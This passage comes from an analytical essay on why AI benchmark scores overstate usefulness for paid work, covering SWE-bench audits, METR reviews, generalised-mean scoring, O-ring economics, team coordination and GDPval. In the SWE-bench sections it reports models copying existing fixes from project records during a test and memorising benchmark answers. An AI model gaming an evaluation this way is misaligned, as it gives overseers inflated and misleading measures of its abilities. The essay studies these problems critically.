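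If scores and performance follow normal distributions, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker about 67% of the time when the correlation is 0.51, and about 60% of the time when it is 0.31, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A large employer benefits considerably from using the scores over hundreds of hires, but will still often choose the wrong person.

The tests work this well partly because employers can ignore abilities that all applicants share. A furniture maker hiring someone to check invoices might test arithmetic and reading, but not whether applicants can remember last week's instructions, because practically all of them can. Memory matters a great deal in the job, but applicants differ so little in it that it hardly affects which of them does the job better.

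We can't assume this about a language model, which may need the same correction every day. The correlation of 0.31 comes from people, so it doesn't apply to a system that may lack an ability all people share. Burden points out that declaring a system fit for a purpose means predicting how it will do on future tasks. For a language model, that prediction has to rest on evidence from language models.

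### From a score to finished work

A model's benchmark score can rise more than its usefulness for several reasons. The model may have remembered the answers instead of solving the items, or its skill may not extend beyond the style of the test. The grader may mark answers incorrectly. The items may not resemble the job, or the model may be unable to do the job with the information and software available at work.

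Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem began as an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own fix. A grader runs tests taken from the original programmer's work, which the model hasn't seen. The model solves the problem only if its code passes all of them.

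### Remembered answers

The original fixes are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for such contamination, in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to get another model to reveal what it had memorized. All three models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to produce the exact change to the code.

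Memory helps most when the tests require something that isn't in the issue. In one problem from Django, a tool for building websites, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. It solved 31 problems, or 6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Memory may also have helped with ordinary problems, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points it added in total. This kind of memory wouldn't help a company with its own unsolved bugs, because there are no existing fixes to remember.

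A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

### Training aimed at the test

A developer can also raise a score, intentionally or not, by training a model on tasks similar to the test. ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring what Matters* that researchers keep the methods that improve scores on a popular benchmark, so over time their methods become suited to it. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can grade, because the program can reward correct answers automatically. Models probably improve faster on such tasks than on work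 that needs a person's judgement.

New questions in the same style can expose contamination. Models did significantly worse on new problems written to resemble GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, than on the originals. Bean and colleagues consider this a likely sign that the originals were in the training data. But new questions in the same style don't expose training aimed at that style. That requires a different kind of task, which testers have used less often. Some of the little evidence available is that Claude Opus 5 improved less on the private Witness games than on ARC-AGI-3.

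### Faulty items

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also checked whether the tests were fair. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One set of tests fails any code without a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue.
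- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. One issue describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were more likely to be faulty because OpenAI chose ones that a model often failed. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is already more than the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated for the whole benchmark, and the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. A programmer who solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score at most 84%.

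A smaller check found far fewer faults. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review code that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. Reviewers would also miss an unfair test if the model's code was wrong anyway, as it may often have been in this sample. The two results are therefore compatible, and OpenAI's is the better guide to the problems that separate the strongest models.

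In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks. It withdrew this advice in July, after a second audit. In that audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate audit in which 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, not counting tasks that are broken because they are too easy to pass.

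The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and let incomplete code pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers named most often. On other broken tasks, the model must have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The top 10 points of the score are therefore poor evidence of programming ability, although they can explain only a small part of the rise from 23.3%.

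### Tasks that are easy to grade

Even a benchmark without faulty items may test the wrong tasks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some tasks invented for the test. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. Exact matching works for a sum but not for a reply to an angry customer, because many replies could be good.

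Benchmark designers also choose tasks that are easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle the awkward numbers in a company's accounts.

Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what its designers say it measures (construct validity). The review gives a fair picture of academic benchmarks up to 2024, but it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its experts also agreed only moderately when two of them rated the same paper.

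### Code that passes the tests but is not acceptable

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic grading with human judgement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of its solutions and judged none good enough to add to the projects unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the programmers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

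METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, while the original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. By this rough estimate, the model had done about two-thirds of the work, although it received full credit in the automatic scoring.

METR later ran a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models to problems from SWE-bench Verified, mixed with 47 of the original human solutions, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, all of which the projects had originally accepted, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion between reviewers.

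To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and they would have turned down about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the reported bug.

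The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the code, so METR doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was also from 2025. But anyone who takes a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues will expect too much.

The study also offers some evidence on whether scores rise faster than usefulness. Automatic scores grew 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rates. This result is much less certain than the 24-point gap. When METR includes only models that were the best of their time, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a very wide margin of error.

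### Missing context and a different harness

A benchmark usually gives the model information that a worker would have to find. In its 2025 study, METR prepared a working copy of each project with the necessary software installed. It also checked that the written issues contained enough information, which was possible because these projects discuss everything in public. If a test stated the furniture maker's unwritten rule about delivery charges, it would measure whether a model can apply the rule but not whether the model would have discovered it.

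A benchmark may also make a model look less useful than it would be in a team. For example, many of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro leave out a requirement that the tests enforce. The model can't ask the maintainers what they want, as the original programmers could and often did at length.

The harness can have a similarly large effect in either direction. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two harnesses. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the programming problems in a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the software around it. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety uses one set-up for every model to make the comparison fair. But a company will use a model with its own files, permissions and tools, and may get better or worse results than the Center did.

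### Two models that both score 80%

Two models can have the same score and be worth very different amounts to an employer. In an invented example, 20% of the invoices in a benchmark are in a foreign currency, and two models each process 80% of all the invoices correctly. Model A has a 20% chance of getting any given invoice wrong. Model B gets every foreign-currency invoice wrong and all the others right.

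If a company's invoices are a different mix, only Model B's success rate changes:

| Share of invoices in a foreign currency | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% |
| 20%, as in the benchmark | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |

Even when a company's invoices have the same mix as the benchmark's, Model B is more useful than Model A if the company knows that Model B is weak on foreign invoices. Suppose the company has 1,000 invoices, and an employee needs 10 minutes to process one and 4 minutes to check one. Doing everything by hand takes 167 hours. With Model A, the employee has to check all 1,000 invoices and redo 200 of them, which takes 100 hours. With Model B, the employee processes the 200 foreign invoices and leaves the rest to the model, which takes 33 hours.

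If the company doesn't know about the weakness, Model B could be worse than Model A, because every payment to a foreign supplier would be wrong. Repeated runs would also help reduce Model A's errors but not Model B's, because Model B would get the same invoices wrong every time. If Model A's errors on separate runs are independent, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time with three runs and about 94% with five.

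Real models fall between these extremes, and their weak points may be hard to guess. Burden imagines a chess program that can beat the world champion but loses to an amateur. A person who can process complicated invoices can almost certainly process simple ones, but a company can't assume the same of a model. Burden recommends reporting which features of a task a system can handle, such as the largest maze it reliably solves, instead of the percentage of mazes it solved. For invoices, this would mean separate results for each currency, language and layout.

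### When a ranking is enough

A flawed benchmark may still put models in the right order. METR says people can use benchmarks to compare models, but warns against taking the scores literally. Whether the order is right depends on whether the flaw affects all models equally. In the next invented example, Model X can solve 70% of sound, unfamiliar tasks and Model Y can solve 65%.

| Condition of the benchmark | Model X | Model Y |
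|---|---|---|
| All tasks sound and unfamiliar | 70% | 65% |
| 30% of the tasks impossible for everyone | 49% | 45.5% |
| Model Y has memorised a random fifth of the tasks | 70% | 72% |

Impossible tasks lower both scores but keep the order. Contamination of one model reverses it.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models and found that models that ranked high on reasoning benchmarks usually ranked high on knowledge benchmarks too. But among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Benchmarks with free-form answers graded by another model differed most from the rest. A ranking based on multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to how well models do writing tasks, although the refusal benchmarks could account for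 part of this result.

The difference between two models' scores must also be larger than chance would produce. If both models score near 80% on a 500-item benchmark and their errors are unrelated, a gap of less than about 5 points could easily be luck. In practice this threshold is usually lower, because the models tend to fail on some of the same items. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with an uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

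A ranking is enough for a developer checking whether a new version is better than the last one, or for a company that has already decided to use a model and is choosing which one. This holds only if the benchmark's flaws affect the models about equally, the gap between their scores is clear, and the tasks resemble the work. A company deciding whether to let a model work unchecked, or how many people it still needs, has to know how often the model succeeds, because even the top-ranked model may fail too often.

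A benchmark can also rank models correctly on what it measures without ranking them by what a buyer needs. In METR's larger study, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus were practically tied, with 61 and 60 solutions passing the automatic tests. But METR found that GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality than code from Anthropic's models, which matters a great deal to a team that has to maintain the code for years.

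## How one weak ability limits a total score or a job

A company may know how good a model is at each part of a job but not how well it will do the whole job, because that also depends on how the parts combine. The AGI Score adds up ten abilities, so ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory, but in many jobs they would not. Most employers couldn't use a bookkeeper who is brilliant at arithmetic but forgets every instruction overnight, even if her total score were average.

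### Averages that give weak scores more weight

The generalised mean is a family of averages that differ in how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. For n scores, written x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

M_p = ((1/n) × Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Low scores matter more as p falls. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

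The next table compares two invented systems with the same ordinary average.

| | Scores of 50% and 50% | Scores of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 40% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 50% | 30% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 50% | 18% |
| Lowest score | 50% | 10% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this family to the AGI Score. He argues that a generally intelligent system needs adequate competence in every essential ability, and that an ordinary average can hide a complete failure in one of them. He averages the results over every value of p from −1 to 1. He excludes lower values because they would make the score depend almost entirely on the weakest ability.

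A score of zero makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. His results use the first version of the AGI Score paper, in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

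GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends entirely on the tiny number used as a floor. Without a floor it would be 0, and with a floor of one thousandth it would be about 31%. The summary figure of 24% depends less on the floor, since it would still be about 22% without one.

A system with no long-term storage but full marks on the other nine abilities would get 90% on the AGI Score and about 38% on Fourati's measure.

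### Whether the sensitivity is insight or artefact

In the current version of the AGI Score paper, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30%. The zero is for long-term memory storage. The next table shows how the total would change if only storage improved.

| Storage score | Ordinary average | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
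| 1% | 57% | 50% | 39% | 9% |
| 10% | 58% | 54% | 49% | 37% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| 100% | 67% | 64% | 61% | 55% |

Raising the storage score from 0 to 10% adds 49 points to the geometric mean, while raising it from 10% to 100% adds only about 13 more. Fourati ran a similar simulation in which storage rose from 0 to 30%. By his formula, GPT-5's overall score would rise from 24% to about 55%, while the ordinary average would rise by three points.

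A system that can't remember anything from one day to the next is unsuitable for every job that requires it, and even a modest memory could make it suitable for many of those jobs at once. Improving GPT-5's mathematics would not make it suitable for any of them, since it already has full marks in mathematics.

But the size of the jump is mostly an artefact. A system that remembered one instruction in a hundred would be hardly more useful than one that remembered none, yet its geometric mean would be 39% instead of 0. A system can also have some of an ability and still score zero for it on the AGI Score, because the points are coarse.

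The result also depends on how the list divides abilities. Early versions of CHC theory treated storage and retrieval as one ability. If the AGI Score did the same and averaged the two, GPT-5 would have 20% for memory instead of 0 and 40%, and its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54% over nine abilities, even though the model itself had not changed. Dividing the list more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati took geometric means within each ability, GPT-5's score for hearing fell from 60% to nearly 0, because the model had no points for rhythm or musical judgement. With a long enough list, almost everyone would have a zero somewhere, and so a geometric mean of 0. A blind lawyer would have one even on the current list, because she would score 0 for vision.

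Fourati also tried his measure on 17 published benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%. The choice of average can change a ranking. GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% compared with 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (about 40% compared with 42%), mainly because it got 3.5% on a test of finding things on a computer screen, where Claude got 36.2%. That gap matters to a company that wants a model to operate its software, but not to one that wants help with contracts. Only the ratio between two scores matters in a geometric mean, so going from 1.0% to 1.6% on a very hard maths contest counts as much as going from 50% to 80% on a different test.

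Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2 as outside support for GPT-5's 24%, which is closer than 58% to the model's results on that test, between 10 and 18%. This is probably a coincidence, because ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test hearing or memory from one day to the next, and the best score on it has since passed 95%.

Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. His measure is a useful warning against reading 57% as "a little over halfway", but the scores alone can't show which value of p is right. The right value depends on what a system needs the abilities for. Economists have studied the same question in production.

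### The O-ring model

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after it. In the O-ring model, a product requires several tasks, and each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, which can be the chance that it goes right or the share of the product's value that survives it. Leaving out machinery and other capital, the model is:

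expected value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If ten steps each go right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten go right about 90% of the time. If one of them goes right only 50% of the time, that figure drops to 46%, even though the average success rate per step is still 94%. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise the overall success rate only to 50%, while bringing the weak step up to 99% would raise it to 90%.

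The same improvement is also worth more when the rest of the work is good. Suppose a model raises one step's success rate from 50% to 90%. In a firm where all the other steps go right in 90% of jobs, the overall success rate rises by 36 percentage points. In a firm where they all go right in 40% of jobs, it rises by 16. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled workers tend to work together. For the same reason, an unreliable model does the most damage in firms where the other steps are most reliable.

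Multiplying scores suits some jobs better than others. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Nobody wants the resulting meal or music. But a translator who ruins one of ten unrelated letters has still produced nine good ones, so an average describes that work well.

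Economists often use the generalised mean to describe how inputs combine, and call it a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. They usually write ρ instead of p. In principle they can estimate ρ from how output responds when inputs change, but they often assume a value. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect economic growth, uses one constant ρ for how human and AI labour combine. *GATE* calls this quite simplified, and says the real relationships are probably richer and change over time.

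### How slow steps limit the overall speed

A weak step can also slow a job down, even if the result is always correct. Suppose AI speeds up 32 hours of an analyst's 40-hour work week by a factor of ten. Those 32 hours shrink to 3.2, but the other 8 remain, so the week's work takes 11.2 hours, which is only about 3.6 times as fast as before.

The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

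overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If f is 80%, making that part a hundred times faster gives an overall speed-up of 4.8. No improvement to that part can raise the overall speed-up to 5, because the other 8 hours of work remain. Once the first part is ten times faster, halving those 8 hours would cut the week to 7.2 hours, while making the first part instantaneous would cut it only to 8.

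AI can also add work. If the analyst spends 4 hours a week checking the model's output, the week's work takes 15.2 hours and the speed-up falls to 2.6.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements show how quickly the length of task a model can handle shrinks as the required reliability rises. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

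In 2025 METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Later that year it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR has since changed its tasks, and newer models can do longer ones, so these figures are useful mainly for the gap between the two horizons. Requiring Opus 4.5 to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% cut the length of task it could be given by about 90%.

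Small risks that accumulate over a task would produce a gap like this. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because a task a third as long gives it a third as many chances to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord has analysed METR's results using this assumption. Under it, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours could do only about four minutes' work with 99% reliability.

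For Opus 4.5, a constant risk of failure per minute would predict an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate, so the model must have failed some fairly short tasks more often than their length would suggest. One likely reason is that those tasks needed something it was bad at. But METR's margins of error are wide, and longer tasks may also contain harder steps. The gap is good evidence that reliability drops quickly as tasks get longer, but weaker evidence that the O-ring formula explains the drop.

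### How people and firms cover a weak step

A firm can give the step a model is weak at to a person. In the ten-step example, a person who gets that step right 99% of the time brings the success rate back to 90%. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of research in the social sciences, quotes the economist David Autor's point that automating some steps of a process makes the remaining human steps more valuable.

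Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when a machine takes over a task, workers can spend the time they save on their remaining tasks. In a simplified version of this idea, a job has three tasks whose qualities multiply, and the quality of each task equals the number of hours a worker spends on it. A worker with six hours spends two on each, and the output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine takes over one task and does it half as well, with a quality of 1, the worker can spend three hours on each of the other two, and the output rises to 3 × 3 × 1 = 9.

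The same example shows why adoption can come in jumps. If machines cost nothing, the firm should automate no tasks while machine quality is below 0.89, one task once it is above that, and two once it passes 1.5. The machines may improve steadily, but the number of tasks the firm should automate doesn't change between these points.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' pay can rise under partial automation. They also conclude that when the tasks in a job depend on one another, the common forecasts that add up each task's exposure to AI overstate how many people will be displaced. Their argument holds only if the remaining tasks benefit from extra time. An editor may do better work with an extra hour, but a receptionist who has to be at the desk until six can't use one in the same way.

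Firms can also rearrange the steps. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps in a row, called a chain. An invented example shows why neighbouring steps matter. Each of three steps takes a person 10 minutes, and checking the AI's work takes 8 minutes, whether it did one step or all three. The AI gets the first and third steps right 95% of the time but the middle one only 55% of the time. The person redoes whatever the AI gets wrong, or the whole chain if any part of it fails.

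| Who does the steps | Average time for the person |
|---|---|
| A person does all three | 30 minutes |
| AI does the first and third, a person does the middle one | 27 minutes |
| AI does all three as one chain | 23 minutes |

Automating the middle step alone isn't worthwhile, because checking and redoing the AI's work would take 12.5 minutes on average, compared with 10 minutes to do the step by hand. Automating it as part of the chain is worthwhile because the person checks once instead of twice. A firm may therefore give AI a step that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* also finds that the gains appear only once the AI is good enough to make longer chains worthwhile. In this example, the chain is no longer worthwhile if the AI's success rate on the middle step falls below about 41%.

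### Checking and retrying

Another reply to the O-ring argument is that a failed step need not ruin the product if someone notices in time. Suppose a model gets a step right half the time, and a check catches every error. With up to four attempts, the model gets the step right 94% of the time. In the ten-step job, this raises the overall success rate from 46% to about 86%.

Most checks miss some errors. If the check misses one in five, it accepts some wrong answers, and even unlimited retries produce a correct step only 83% of the time. The success rate for the whole job then stays at 76%. The check has become the weak step, so better checking would help more than further attempts.

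Retrying a task works well for random mistakes but does little when the model lacks a needed ability. For example, a model that can't process foreign invoices will fail on them every time.

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that AI will make any work that can be measured almost free to carry out, so the main limit on economic growth will be people's capacity to verify the results. Their argument is more convincing for a legal opinion than for arithmetic, which a program can check at almost no cost. Programming is in between. Automatic tests catch many errors, but in METR's study the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed.

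### When a weak ability doesn't matter

Some very valuable tools have almost none of the ten abilities. A pocket calculator can't read, see, hear or plan, so its geometric mean on the AGI Score would be 0. Accountants still bought millions of them and supplied the missing abilities themselves.

A low score on one ability therefore limits a system mainly in jobs it has to do alone. The system's weakest relevant ability may determine whether a company can use it to replace a whole worker. A company that wants a tool for its staff should consider the abilities of the person and the tool together. The same applies to any team that includes AI systems.

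### Teams and the coordination threshold

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) study teams as the unit of analysis. They argue that benchmarks test one system at a time, whereas the competitors in the economy are firms. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Legg co-wrote the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

In their main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. They measure competence with the harmonic mean, so either one alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill and so has a competence of 5, even though no member has improved. If competence were an ordinary average, the coder alone would already have a 5, and hiring writers would add nothing. The benefit of combining specialists therefore depends on a person's strengths not making up for their weaknesses.

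Copies of a single AI system can't gain in this way because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses. If one copy misreads clocks, the others do too. In the model, this is why a team of people can outperform AI even when the AI is more capable than the average person.

Their other ability is coordination, which covers how well agents work together as a firm grows. With m workers and an average coordination of c, the output per worker is:

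output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm adds people, because everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. The firm's best size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

| Average coordination | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 (the specialists in the example) | 6 |
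| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.97 (the coordinators in the example) | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Greater competence raises a group's output at every size but doesn't change the best size. An AI that was better than everyone at coding and writing, but no better than people at coordinating, would still work best in groups of about seven copies. Once its coordination value passes 1, larger firms always produce more per worker than smaller ones, and in a large enough market a single giant AI firm takes over almost all production.

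The example also includes two coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 at both coding and writing, so they would rank last on a test of individual skills. A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70, less than anyone else. Adding one coordinator to each team of six specialists raises total output from 165 to 182, and each coordinator earns 2.41.

According to Imas and colleagues, today's AI systems are still poor at coordination. They cite tests in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, often because agents lost information when handing work over or didn't check the work properly. They also report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. But copies of a model might eventually coordinate better than people, since they can pass on their complete working state and have no careers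 to advance.

In one scenario, the AI's coding and writing skills stay fixed at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. The AI's scores on a coding and writing benchmark would not have changed. In another scenario, the AI's skills improve while its coordination stays fixed, and a firm that employs both people and AI replaces its specialists gradually.

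Imas and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts. They chose the numbers for illustration and call this formula "a little 'ad hoc'", although their general model allows others. The threshold at exactly 1 comes from the mathematics, and the takeover by one firm is a result for extremely large markets. They expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limits on capacity to prevent anything so extreme. No established test measures c for a real AI system, so nobody can say how close current systems are to the threshold.

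The argument for measuring coordination doesn't depend on those details. If handovers between agents fail often, improving individual skills will help little with work that needs many agents, just as better mathematical ability helps little in a system with no memory. Imas says most benchmarks don't yet track coordination. He also expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. In the example, the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 when AI matching the average person in competence and coordination arrives, but all fourteen people keep their jobs.

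## What measurements of paid work have found

Faulty tests, missing context and weak steps all suggest that benchmark scores overstate how much paid work AI systems can do, but they don't show by how much. Researchers have tried to measure the gap using tests built from paid tasks, workplace experiments and records, and data on whole firms. Evidence closer to real work is harder to interpret because more things besides the model affect the result.

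### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on office work from 44 occupations. To choose them, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote from a price list. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

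Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. The published scores come from 220 of the tasks, and each comparison took over an hour. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, while GPT-5 won or tied about 39%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, that model later won or tied 84.9%, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

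OpenAI built GDPval and reports its own models' scores on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a newer flagship model, gives no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra on GDPval tasks and found that it took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a report for Epoch AI, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that this version of the test uses a model to rank other models' answers, so it doesn't compare those answers with a professional's work.

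A win rate of 84.9% doesn't mean that a model can take over 84.9% of the work, because someone still has to find out which answers are good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

The experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's answer. GPT-5 answered in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as an expert. However, the time spent on review and repeated work cancels most of that speed advantage. The last two rows of the next table extend the calculation, assuming answering and reviewing take as long as they did with GPT-5.

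| | Win rate | Expected time per task | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| GPT-5.5 (wins and ties) | 84.9% | 174 minutes | 2.3 times |
| A perfect model, with review | 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

The formula understates the models' usefulness because an expert could often repair a weak answer instead of starting again. Other experts reviewed the answers on which GPT-5 had lost. They rated nearly half of them acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and preferred GPT-5's answer in another 23%. They rated the remaining 29% bad or catastrophic, which is about 18% of all GPT-5's answers. The formula also overstates the models' usefulness because it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of the losing answers catastrophic, for example because they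 insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

GDPval also gives the model all the information it needs, and leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. To test how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, so GPT-5 had to figure out where the data was and what the result should look like. It did worse, mainly because it couldn't work out the missing context.

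### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from 240 complete freelance projects. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers from the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work. A few projects came from other sources. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, based on photographs. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours, and cost an average of $633.

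Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and pass it if it meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The judges agreed with each other about 94% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

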